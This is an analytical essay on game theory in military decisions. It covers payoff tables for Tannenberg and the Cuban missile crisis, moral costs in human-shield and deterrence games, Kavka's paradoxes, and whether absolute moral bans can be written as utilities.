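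Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, reported that facts revealed long after 1954 were relevant to the core of Haywood's paper. These facts probably concern the Avranches case, because the secret of Ultra, the Allied reading of coded German messages, came out in the 1970s. Weidner, writing for Warfare History Network, argues that, contrary to what Bradley said, an early Ultra warning gave the Americans plenty of time to prepare for the German attack, but other accounts treat the warning as a myth.

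If Bradley did know about the attack, he needed only the first column of the table, in which holding scores 6 and his other options score 2 and 1. Holding is also the maximin choice, so he would have given the same order whether he was guarding against everything the Germans could do or responding to what he knew they would do. The table is still a good exercise, but Bradley's decision is not evidence that successful commanders reason by maximin.

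### A method for Army staffs

Haywood did not explain how a staff should assign numbers to the outcomes of a future battle. Cantwell (2003) proposes a ten-step method in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a monograph written at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. The staff draw a table with a row for each of their own courses of action and a column for each of the enemy's. They rank their own courses, rank the enemy's replies within each row, and mark every cell as a win, a loss or even. They give the best cell a number equal to the total number of cells, and the worst cell a 1. They then number the other wins downwards from the best cell and the other losses upwards from the worst, and the even cells get the numbers in between.

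Once the numbers are in place, the staff strike out every course of action that another dominates. They then look for a single cell that is an equilibrium. If there isn't one, they use a graph or a computer program to find the best mixed strategy.

Cantwell's worked example is the Tannenberg campaign of August 1914, in which a German army faced two Russian armies that together outnumbered it but were separated by a region of lakes. In the table, "fix" means to keep an enemy force from moving elsewhere, and 24 is the best result for Germany.

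| German course of action | Russians attack north only | Attack south only | Attack both | Attack north, fix south | Attack south, fix north | Defend in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack north, fix south** | 24 | 23 | 22 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| **Attack south, fix north** | 16 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| **Defend in place** | 13 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| **Defend along the Vistula** | 21 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 9 | 18 |

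Falling back to the Vistula river is better for the Germans than attacking south or defending in place, whatever the Russians do, which eliminates those two rows. Attacking north while fixing the south is always better for the Russians than their first three options, which eliminates those columns. In the remaining game, the Germans can guarantee themselves a payoff of 9 with a single plan, and the Russians can hold them to 10. The best German mixed strategy is to defend along the Vistula with a probability of 92.3% and attack north with a probability of 7.7%, for an expected payoff of about 9.46.

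These percentages are too precise, because the staff have only put the outcomes in order, and mixed strategies depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that defending along the Vistula against a northern attack is worth 14 instead of 10, and that the outcomes ranked 11 to 14 have values between 14 and 15. The order of the 24 outcomes hasn't changed, but the Germans should now attack north 29% of the time instead of 8%. Eliminating dominated courses and finding the maximin choice require only an order, so those parts of the method are sound.

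The Germans attacked in the south and won, although by this table they should never have considered attacking there. Cantwell reports that some historians think the plan worked because the Russians failed to press their advantage in the north. A commander who plans against the enemy's capabilities, and so assumes that it will do its worst, can't count on such a failure or exploit it. Haywood's example of the opposite error was Pearl Harbor, where the Americans hadn't prepared for an attack that Japan was able to make. Cantwell wants commanders to guard against the worst case first, and then use intelligence to improve the plan. He concedes that they seldom have enough forces to cover everything the enemy could do.

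He also suggests that a staff can read the value of intelligence from the table. His example is the difference between the 9 the Germans get on the Vistula if the Russians attack south and the 18 they get if the Russians defend in depth. But learning that the Russians would defend in depth would be worth nothing to the Germans, because they would stay on the Vistula anyway. The Germans would gain from learning of a Russian attack in the south, since they could then attack north and get 15 instead of 9.

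Cantwell acknowledges that a mixed strategy is beneficial over many repetitions, but commanders rarely fight the same battle twice. Mixed strategies may suit convoys and flights, which commanders do repeat, and Haywood also thought they were most useful for small units. Cantwell also notes that political pressure made a retreat to the Vistula extremely undesirable for Germany. His payoffs measured only physical effects on the opposing force, so including political effects would have changed them.

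He concludes that the Army should adopt game theory to organise what a staff knows and to make better decisions under uncertainty. He supports this with worked examples and a staff-college exercise, but doesn't compare staffs that used the method with staffs that didn't. His most convincing argument is that officers have to consider every enemy reply to every plan, though they would do this by filling in the table even if they never solved the game. *The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level*, another Army monograph, makes a similarly modest case. It identifies three obstacles: the complexity of operations, the changing interactions between the parties, and mathematics that most staff officers haven't learned. It proposes that planners use basic games with simple arithmetic to understand the other actors' motives and compare courses of action.

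### Threats and credibility

Kenney and the Japanese each had to choose without seeing the other's choice. In a sequential game, one player sees the other's move before replying. The analyst solves it backwards, first finding the last mover's best choice and then the earlier player's best move in anticipation of it.

A threat is an attempt to influence such a game in advance. It is credible only if the opponent expects the threatener to carry it out. Suppose Green announces that it will bomb the Purple base unless Purple leaves the village within two days. If Purple refuses, Green would send in troops instead, because the ground assault came out slightly ahead of the strike in the decision tree. If Purple's leaders know this, they won't believe the threat, even though the bombing would hurt them badly.

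Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes three ways to make a commitment credible: reduce one's freedom of action, change one's future payoffs, or manipulate the risk that things will go wrong. Green could use the first by giving the air force irrevocable orders to strike at the deadline, and the second by staking its reputation with its allies on carrying out the strike. The third is the basis of brinkmanship, the strategy of exposing both sides to a growing risk of disaster until one gives way.

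### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites being built in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. After nearly a week of rising danger, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within a few months.

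*Brinkmanship*, the chapter on the Cuban missile crisis in Dixit and Skeath's textbook, begins with a simple threat of nuclear war. The United States can threaten or do nothing, and if it threatens, the Soviets can withdraw or defy it. The payoffs are rough guesses. The Soviets may be "soft" and prefer withdrawing to fighting, or they may be hard-liners who would rather fight than be humiliated.

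| Outcome | United States | Soviets, if soft | Soviets, if hard-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threat, Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Threat, Soviets defy it, nuclear war | −10 | −8 | −4 |

Soft Soviets withdraw when threatened, because a payoff of −4 is better than −8. The United States anticipates this and expects 1 from a threat and −2 from doing nothing, so it should threaten. Hard-line Soviets would defy the threat, and the United States would then do better to accept the missiles.

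Kennedy didn't know which type he faced. If *p* is the probability that the Soviets are hard-line, a threat has an expected payoff of −10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 − 11*p*. This is better than −2 only if *p* is below 3/11, about 0.27. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at "between one out of three and even", and the chapter treats this as his estimate of *p*. Even the low end is above 0.27, so on these numbers a flat threat of war was too dangerous to make. If nuclear war has a payoff of −100 for the United States, *p* must be below about 0.03 for the threat to be the better choice.

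Kennedy could reduce the threat by making war possible instead of certain. Let *q* be the probability that Soviet defiance leads to war, with the United States backing down otherwise. Soft Soviets would then get 2 − 10*q* from defiance and −4 from withdrawal, so they withdraw only if *q* is above 0.6. Hard-liners defy the threat whatever *q* is. The United States prefers the threat to doing nothing only if

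*q* < 0.375(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A risk of war can be both big enough to move soft Soviets and small enough for the United States to accept only if *p* is below about 0.38. Between 0.27 and 0.38, a threat of certain war is too large, but a threat that carries only a risk of war can still work. Above 0.38, no risk meets both conditions, and the United States should give in.

The margin for error is narrow. Suppose Kennedy thinks *p* is 0.35 and creates a risk of 0.65, which is above the 0.6 he needs and below the limit of about 0.70. He has accepted an overall chance of nuclear war of 0.35 × 0.65, or 23%. If the Soviets rate the humiliation of withdrawal at −5 instead of −4, only a risk above 0.7 would make them withdraw, so his threat fails. If a general exceeds his orders and the real risk is 0.8, Kennedy has taken a greater risk than he meant to accept. The chapter therefore advises starting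 with a small risk and raising it slowly, as Kennedy did by beginning with a speech and a blockade.

This kind of threat is credible only if the threatener can't call off the war at the last moment. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the theory, compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Nobody would believe a climber who said he would jump, but he can frighten the other by standing where either might slip. In 1962, several events could have led to a war that neither leader had chosen. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures instead of the gentler ones that the Secretary of Defense had ordered. A Soviet officer in Cuba had an American plane shot down without Moscow's approval, and the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo. A threat also implies a promise that the danger will end if the opponent complies.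 If the Soviets feared that Kennedy couldn't restrain his generals, they had less reason to withdraw.

In the textbook model of the Cuban missile crisis, only the United States makes threats. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) lets both sides choose whether to hold out or concede on each of the crisis's thirteen days. A side gains 1 if only the other concedes and loses 1 if only it concedes. Each side would lose between 0 and 10 from a war, and only that side knows its own loss. A leader who would lose less than 1 never concedes. If neither side concedes on a given day, war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1% and rises sharply at the end. The model gives a chance of war near 50% on the last Saturday and near 60% over the whole crisis.

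Dixit and colleagues stress that their inputs, including the daily risks, are guesses, so the 60% largely follows from their assumptions. The calculation does show how daily risks add up when two stubborn governments each wait for the other to give way. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that the much higher estimates of more senior officials had been right, because he hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control.

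### What the payoffs measure

Kenney's payoffs were days of bombing, Bradley's were military positions, and those at Tannenberg were a staff's ranking of physical effects. None of these tables has an entry for civilians or for the number of soldiers killed in getting the result. The same is true of the village game with Purple's reserve. Green's best mixed strategy in that game is to order the ground assault three times in eight, and the calculation leaves out the 700 civilian casualties the assault would cause.

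Adding civilian casualties to a zero-sum payoff doesn't fix this. If villagers' deaths lower Green's payoff, they must raise Purple's by the same amount, even though half of the civilian casualties would be Purple's own people. If the payoff is instead Purple's losses minus Green's, every dead Purple civilian counts as a gain for Green. A planner can subtract a moral cost from Green's payoff alone, but then the game is no longer zero-sum.

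Cantwell notes that both sides claimed victory after the Gulf War of 1991, the allies because they had achieved their objectives and Saddam Hussein's government because it had survived. Cantwell thinks the zero-sum assumption is safer for a single battle than for a whole war, since in a battle one side's loss directly benefits the other. That may be true of ground and ships, but if both sides want a village to remain standing, its destruction is a loss to both.

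Military analysts knew early on that they needed more than two-player zero-sum games. Kahn and Mann (1957), writing at the RAND Corporation for a planned book on military planning, included games that aren't zero-sum and games with more than two players. The Cuban missile crisis game isn't zero-sum either, since nuclear war is terrible for both sides. The chapter rates nuclear war at −10 for the United States and only −8 for soft Soviets, on the ground that a democracy cares more for its citizens, so the payoffs already include concern for human life.

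Undersecretary of State George Ball raised another moral concern during the same crisis, when Kennedy's advisers were considering an air strike on the missile sites. He opposed a surprise attack, which he likened to Pearl Harbor. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, supported Ball. The textbook's game starts with a choice between making a threat and doing nothing, so it has no branch for a surprise attack and no payoff that could include Ball's objection.

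## What moral costs do to a game

A planner who adds a moral cost to a decision lowers the score of one option. In a game, the same cost can also change what the opponent does, and the result may be worse for the player with the moral cost or for the people it was meant to protect.

Reed and Jones cite Dixit and Skeath's textbook for the claim that game theory assumes self-interest, but the textbook allows for unselfish players. It assumes only that players are rational, meaning that each works out and follows the strategy that best serves their payoffs. The economist Herbert Gintis (2005) likewise notes that the standard model requires only consistent preferences, which can include preferences about what happens to others.

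### Caring about the other player

Many textbook examples use selfish payoffs, such as money or time in prison. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police separate two prisoners and invite each to testify against the other. *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, gives the payoffs in years of prison. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

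| | B testifies | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A testifies** | −3, −3 | 0, −5 |
| **A stays silent** | −5, 0 | −1, −1 |

Testifying is better for each prisoner whatever the other does. Both therefore testify and serve three years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

Now suppose that each prisoner minds a year of the other's sentence *a* times as much as a year of their own. If B stays silent, A gets −1 − *a* from silence and −5*a* from testifying, so silence is better if *a* is above 1/4. If B testifies, A gets −5 from silence and −3 − 3*a* from testifying, so silence is better only if *a* is above 2/3.

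Prisoners with an *a* above 2/3 will both stay silent, and those with an *a* below 1/4 will both testify. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria. Two people who care half as much about each other as about themselves can still serve three years each, because neither trusts the other to stay silent.

Guilt changes the game differently. Suppose a prisoner feels guilty about testifying only if the other stayed silent. If the guilt lowers the prisoner's payoff by more than 1, silence becomes the best response to silence. But however strong that guilt is, testifying remains the best response to testimony, because the prisoner doesn't feel it in that case.

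The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's military version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two artillerymen can flee from an advancing enemy or stay at their guns. She argues that moral norms let people cooperate where self-interest would prevent it. A norm against abandoning a comrade can let the gunners cooperate, but if it works like the prisoners' guilt, each will stay only if he expects the other to stay too.

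According to *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* (2012), a group of altruists can end up with a lower total payoff than a group of selfish players, even in a game where everyone's position is the same. This can happen only at an unstable equilibrium, roughly one that players would move further away from after a small disturbance.

### Robots and selfish utility

Kuipers uses games like these to argue that designers shouldn't define a robot's utility as its own reward. In the standard approach to AI, a rational agent maximises expected utility. That utility could reflect everyone's welfare, but designers often make it selfish because that is easier to program. Kuipers thinks a selfish utility may be acceptable in entertainment and perhaps in war, but expects it to discourage cooperation when robots live among people.

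Kuipers gives the example of a game about trust. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the $15 into $40, and can then either give her half or keep everything. If Bob cares only about money, he will keep everything. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't invest, and between them they miss out on $25. Kuipers notes that ordinary people typically do better than the equilibrium in such games. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Social interactions* attributes people's behaviour to concern for others and a preference for fairness, as well as to self-interest.

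Making everyone's welfare the robot's utility isn't a complete solution either. Kuipers objects that it would be impossibly demanding, conflict with responsibilities to family and community, and be hard to compute. In the trust game, the total is $40 whether Bob shares or not, so if he values Alice's dollars as much as his own, he has no reason to prefer sharing. Betraying her would have to carry a moral cost of more than 20 to make him share. A dislike of inequality would also work. If each dollar of difference between them bothered Bob as much as losing 60 cents, keeping the $40 would be worth only 16 to him, less than the 20 he gets by sharing.

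Alice has to know this about Bob before she invests, which is why Kuipers emphasizes trust so strongly. He wants robots to earn it by behaving predictably and explaining what they do. His tentative exception for war is harder to defend, because the two artillerymen are in a war and need to trust each other.

### Human shields

An enemy can also exploit a moral cost. Suppose a defender wants to protect an arms depot and can put civilians on the roof as shields, at a cost to itself of 1. The attacker sees whether the shields are there, then strikes or holds. A strike gains the attacker 4 and costs the defender 4. If the attacker hits the shields, it also bears a moral cost of *c*. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

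| | Attacker strikes | Attacker holds |
|---|---|---|
| **No shields** | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Shields** | −5, 4 − *c* | −1, 0 |

Without shields, the attacker strikes because striking is worth 4 to it and holding back is worth 0. With shields, it strikes only if *c* is below 4. If *c* is 3, the defender would lose 5 with shields and 4 without them, so it doesn't use them. If *c* is 5, shields stop the strike and the defender loses 1 instead of 4, so it puts civilians on the roof.

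As *c* rises from 3 to 5, the attacker's payoff falls from 4 to 0, even though the attacker hits no shields in either case. It loses because it cares about the civilians and the defender knows this. Its greater concern doesn't make the civilians safer either, because that concern is why the defender puts them on the roof.

*The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) describes such a case from the 2008–2009 war in Gaza. Israel aired clips that showed Hamas placing civilians on the roofs of buildings suspected of holding arms, and Israel held back. Shields work best for minor targets. If a missile launcher were about to fire, destroying it might be worth 40 to the attacker instead of 4, and a *c* of 5 wouldn't protect it.

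The moral cost also depends on who the shields are. *A Chink in the Armor*, a law review article, cites a UN report that Syrian soldiers made children stand at the windows of a bus carrying troops to a raid on the children's village. The people most likely to attack the bus were the children's families and neighbours, for whom *c* would have been very high. By contrast, according to Ethics & International Affairs, civilians who volunteer as shields take an active role in the fighting and become legitimate targets. An attacker who accepts this may have a *c* below 4, and would then strike.

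The defender may not know what *c* is. Suppose it thinks *c* is 5 with probability *p*, and 3 otherwise. Its expected payoff from using shields is −*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is better than −4 if *p* is above 1/4. A defender who thinks there is a 30% chance that the attacker is scrupulous (*c* = 5) will therefore use shields, even though it thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker will hit them.

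*Human shields* (Humphreys 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where rebels choose what share of their fighters to hide among civilians. Let *θ* be the cost to the state of each unit of violence in populated areas, and *k* the effectiveness of that violence against the hidden fighters. The state attacks only if the share in hiding exceeds *θ*/*k*. If everyone knows both numbers, the rebels hide exactly that share and the state doesn't attack. With *θ* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.6, they hide half their fighters. If the state becomes more reluctant and *θ* rises to 0.45, they hide three-quarters. Civilians die only if there is some uncertainty. For example, when neither the rebels nor the public knows *θ*, the states that care least about civilians attack and more moderate ones don't.

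Purple may have misjudged the value of shields in the village case. Keeping the villagers there gives Green a reason to bomb the base instead of sending in troops, and the bombing would cause far more Purple casualties than the assault. If Purple had let everyone go, Green could have used the assault with little or no harm to civilians. Green can strike somewhere else, whereas an opponent with only one target would have to strike it or hold back.

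### Reputation and the defender's scruples

An attacker with no conscience may still fear condemnation. If hitting human shields would cost it 5 in lost support, it will hold back, just as an attacker with a moral cost of 5 would. The two costs add up, so a moral cost of 2 and a loss of support of 3 are together enough to deter a strike. Vestner, in *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, describes the attacker's dilemma: striking may undermine the legitimacy of its operation, but holding back puts it at a military disadvantage.

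The attacker's disgrace can also benefit the defender. Suppose conscience and reputation together lower the attacker's payoff by only 3, so it will strike, and news of dead civilians is worth 2 to the defender. Using shields now gives the defender −3 instead of −4, so it puts civilians on the roof even though it knows the attacker will hit them. In Humphreys's model, informed rebels deliberately draw fire only if they value their reputation more than the state values its own, they are relatively popular to begin with, and the public does not take humane conduct by the state as a sign that the rebels are inhumane.

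The defender may have moral costs too. If using shields at all has a moral cost of more than 3 for the defender, it won't use them, and an attacker with a *c* of 5 can strike the depot and gain 4. The threat of prosecution can have the same effect, since using human shields is a war crime. A defender who objects only to the shields' deaths will still use them if it is sure that the attacker will hold. When it isn't sure, the objection raises the confidence it needs. For example, if the deaths have a moral cost of 8, the defender must be more than 75% confident that the attacker will hold, compared with 25% without the objection.

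Moral costs can even help an aggressor. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker and two potential victims who can resist together. Up to a point, raising the moral or reputational cost of an attack makes attacks less likely. But if an attack happens despite a high cost, the second victim may infer that the attacker had a motive specific to the first. It then feels safer and has less reason to join the fight. Above a certain cost, the joint defence can break down, and the attacker can deal with its victims separately.

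### A moral cost of retaliating

Scruples can also weaken a threat. Suppose Purple can attack Green, in which case Purple would gain 4 and Green would lose 4. If Green retaliated, Purple would lose 6, and Green would gain 2 because further attacks would be harder. Retaliation would also kill civilians, at a moral cost to Green of *m*.

If *m* is below 2, Green would retaliate and leave Purple with −2, so Purple doesn't attack and nobody gets hurt. If *m* is above 2, Green wouldn't retaliate, so Purple attacks and Green loses 4. If Green had no scruples, Purple wouldn't attack, and Green wouldn't kill any civilians.

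This happens only if Purple knows about the scruple. As long as Purple thinks the chance of retaliation is above two-thirds, it won't attack, even if Green would never retaliate. Green therefore has a reason to hide its scruple, or to make retaliation partly automatic, as in brinkmanship.

An article in Ethics & International Affairs compares the ethics of deterrence and shielding. Conventional deterrence threatens to kill enemy civilians, who haven't consented to the risk. Shielding puts the defender's own civilians at risk. According to the article, this is permissible only if they consent or the defender conscripts them fairly. The article concludes that if deterrence is permissible, shielding under those conditions must be too. A reader who is sure that shielding is wrong even then could use the same argument to doubt deterrence.

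### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Hiding moral scruples doesn't help a player whose bluffs would be detected. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff, so it must intend to carry out the threat. Yet retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

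Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and defines it by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. The intention would very likely deter the offence. The threatened sanction would do very great harm, but about as much as the offence or less. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

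He adds the moral assumption that when a very great deal is at stake, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility. He limits it to preventing disasters that involve serious injustice, and to acts with at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. With these limits, even someone who believes in absolute prohibitions could accept it.

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong. Suppose that *m* is 8 in the game with Purple. After an attack, Green would get −10 if it retaliated and −4 if it didn't. But if a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 5%, Green's expected payoff is −0.5 with the intention and −4 without it. So Green should form the intention, although acting on it would be the worst thing Green could do.

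This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack first is as bad as one who succeeds. Kavka replies that an intention normally matters because of the acts it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention affects what someone else does, and the defender never carries it out if it works.

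His second paradox is that a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate. A person can rationally intend to do something only if he sees adequate reasons for doing it, and this defender sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He can promise himself that he will retaliate, but that only amounts to trying to form the intention.

The third paradox follows from the other two. If the defender ought to have the intention, and can't have it while he remains good and rational, it may be right for him to corrupt himself. A government might do this by training its leaders to enjoy revenge. Kavka recognises that this conclusion conflicts with two more principles: that the right act is the one a good person would do, and that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous.

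### Replies to Kavka

One response is to keep the Wrongful Intentions Principle and give up deterrence. Anthony Kenny argued that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it involves a conditional intention to kill innocent people. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the argument from intention but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis accepts that the paradox can arise but praises Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases from the rest. In the rest, forming the intention may be wrong for simpler reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work. Lewis also thinks real nuclear deterrence doesn't require the intention, because a large arsenal is frightening whatever its owner intends. If so, Green can deter Purple without forming an intention it thinks wrong.

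Many strategists held that using nuclear weapons would be irrational but that threatening to use them could be rational. Kroon (1996) examines this view in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. David Gauthier had rejected it in a 1984 article on deterrence, arguing that if forming the intention to retaliate maximises expected utility, carrying it out is rational too, even after deterrence has failed. By this standard, Green should adopt a policy of retaliation if the chance of an attack would then be below 40%. If Purple attacks anyway, Green should retaliate and accept −10 instead of −4.

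This lets a rational agent form the intention, because he no longer sees conclusive reasons against the act. But it means accepting that retaliation is rational when there is no longer an attack to prevent. Gauthier was also writing about rationality, and showing that retaliation is rational wouldn't make it right. Kavka's defender would still have moral reasons against killing millions of people.

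Gauthier later changed his position, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he treats promises and threats differently. On this view, a plan is worth carrying out only if the person will do better than if they had never adopted it. Bob's promise to share the $40 passes this test, since he ends up with $20 and would have had only $5 if Alice hadn't invested. Green's threat fails because retaliating after an attack leaves Green with −10, while never making the threat would have left it with −4. A rational Green would therefore not retaliate. If Purple knows this, the threat won't deter it, and Kavka's problem returns.

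### Rapoport, Schelling and Green

Some critics objected to Cold War strategists' whole way of thinking. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists had no sound basis for assigning a probability to nuclear war, since nobody could observe how often such wars happen. He also used the prisoner's dilemma to show that two sides can each reason correctly about their own advantage and still arrive at a disaster for both.

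Rapoport's deeper complaint was that strategic thinking starts from how to gain an advantage over an opponent, while someone guided by conscience also asks what sort of person they will become if they gain it. He didn't think strategists could meet this objection by adding another number to the payoffs, because a conscientious person might refuse to treat the conflict as a game at all.

Thomas Schelling reviewed the book in the *American Economic Review* the same year and rejected Rapoport's picture of strategists as people whose methods had replaced their consciences. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling had already treated pure conflict as a special case and concentrated on situations where opponents also share interests, such as avoiding a war. He assumed that players act on a consistent set of values, but didn't require those values to be selfish.

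The human-shield game gives some support to both Schelling and Rapoport. As Schelling's approach allows, the analysis includes the attacker's conscience as *c*. But in the same analysis, an attacker with a *c* of 5 would gain 4 if the defender believed it cared less, and the surest way to be believed might be to stop caring. Rapoport's question is what such an attacker would become. Kavka's third paradox raises the same worry about a defender who corrupts himself to make a threat credible.

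In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists such as Herman Kahn and Schelling gave deterrence the appearance of a science, although their conclusions depended on political and moral assumptions that their techniques couldn't test. In the human-shield game, an analyst can prove that the attacker's behaviour changes when *c* passes 4, but the proof doesn't help the analyst decide how much the lives of the people on the roof should count.

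## Whether a duty can be written as a utility

In the human-shield game, a number, *c*, represented the attacker's conscience, and a valuable enough target could outweigh it. Someone who believes that soldiers must never kill civilians will object that no number is high enough. Whether a utility can express this belief depends on how that person treats risk, because a ban on actions that are certain to kill civilians differs mathematically from a ban on actions with any chance of killing them.

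### What a utility requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s, worked out when utilities can represent a person's preferences. Their conditions concern preferences among lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Two of the conditions, which also apply to weighted sums, are that the person can compare any two options and that her preferences are transitive. The independence condition requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same. The continuity condition requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good for her as getting B for certain.

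If she meets all four conditions, every outcome has a utility such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that these utilities are finite and that only their zero and unit are arbitrary. The lottery ticket that the businesswoman found as good as $30,000 is an example of a gamble that continuity guarantees.

None of this requires her to care only about consequences in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* applies the same mathematics to what a person ought to do, with utility standing for the strength of the reasons to bring about an outcome. The description of an outcome can include who acted and why. A villager's death can therefore have a much lower utility for Green if Green's soldiers cause it than if a landslide does.

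### Why an absolute ban breaks continuity

Green could free the village without harming anyone or anything (outcome A), free it but break a window in a shrine (B), or free it but kill a villager (C). A commander with utilities of 1, 0.9999 and 0 for these outcomes would be indifferent between the broken window and a gamble between A and C with a one in 10,000 chance of killing the villager.

A commander who refuses to take any chance of killing a villager for a lesser good has no such point of indifference. She prefers the broken window to a gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a villager, or even one in a billion, and would switch only if the chance were zero. Her preferences violate continuity, so no set of finite utilities can represent them.

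Martin Smith doesn't think it obvious that reasonable values have to satisfy continuity, since many people would say that a minor benefit never justifies risking a disaster. But most of these people would make a short drive to the pharmacy for a friend who feels a headache coming on, though they know there is a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. Anyone who thinks the trip is permissible accepts a small enough risk of killing someone for a trivial benefit.

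An army that accepted no risk of killing civilians couldn't fight at all. In Reed and colleagues' scenario, the air strike causes no civilian casualties, but there is always some chance that a cook or a prisoner is inside the base, so a ban on any such risk would rule out the strike as well as the assault. If the ban covered only cases where killing is certain, it would hardly ever apply, because, as Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, almost nothing is completely certain.

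### Large, infinite and lexical costs

The simplest repair is to give a violation a very large but finite negative utility. Suppose Green's planners count each soldier saved as 1 and the killing of a civilian as −1,000. They would then break the ban when killing one civilian would save more than 1,000 soldiers, or when taking a 1% risk of killing one would save more than ten. Huemer favours this approach, in which a reason's weight is multiplied by the probability that it applies. He thinks it allows rights to be extremely important, and doubts that there is evidence for anything stricter. An absolutist would object that it still permits killing a civilian if enough soldiers would be saved.

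Finite utilities can also represent a ban that no benefit can outweigh, provided that the benefits have an upper limit. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives never has a utility above 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. An act is then always wrong if the killing is certain, but a risk of up to 10% can be justified if enough lives are at stake. These utilities satisfy continuity, so ordinary expected utility can represent an absolute ban on killing that is certain, but not a ban on every risk of killing.

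The ceiling has odd effects on other choices too. Suppose that saving *n* soldiers is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 100), which approaches 100 as *n* rises. Saving 900 soldiers is worth 90, and saving a million is worth 99.99. A commander with these utilities would rather save 900 for certain than take a 90% chance of saving a million, which has an expected utility of 89.99. The thousandth soldier saved also counts for far less than the first. Martin Smith objects to this kind of repair because it gives different people's wellbeing different values.

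An infinite negative utility avoids the ceiling, but it gives very different risks the same expected utility. In Martin Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose among three drugs that all cure the disease but may cause a fatal reaction. The table shows each drug's expected utility if death has a utility of −1,000, if it has a utility of minus infinity, and if the doctor uses the lexical method, in which the first number in each pair takes precedence.

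| Chance of a fatal reaction | Finite cost | Infinite cost | Lexical utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −200 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| 1% | −10 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| 1 in 100 million | −0.00001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

Any chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs tie and the doctor may pick any of them. Two deaths also count as no worse than one. If fulfilling a duty also has infinite positive value, an option with some chance of fulfilling one duty and violating another has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Tarsney suggests in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that nearly every option is like this.

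Lexical utilities solve the doctor's problem. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, and the decision maker compares options on the first number and uses the second only to break a tie. If death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), no number of headaches is as bad as a death, and the third drug is the best. A list of utilities can represent any preferences that meet all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions except continuity.

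But the second number matters only when the first numbers are exactly equal, which is rare. The drive to the pharmacy scores (−0.00000001, 0), which is worse than any number of headaches, so under this rule the driver should stay at home. If one of Green's plans had a one in 100 million greater chance of killing a civilian than another, Green would have to choose the other, even if that meant losing 5,000 more soldiers.

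One response is to ignore risks that are small enough. Martin Smith considers a cut-off of one in 50 million, below which a possible death is left out of the calculation and the driver may go to the pharmacy. But the result can depend on how finely the planner divides up the possibilities. Suppose a shell is equally likely to land on any of 10,000 patches of ground, and the planner ignores outcomes with a probability below one in 1,000. If each patch counts as a separate outcome, the planner will ignore every place the shell could land. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how improbable. By that standard, a death that would require a freak failure of a reliable guidance system might be negligible, while an equally improbable death from a gun that scatters its shells at random might not.

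### A limit on the risk of killing

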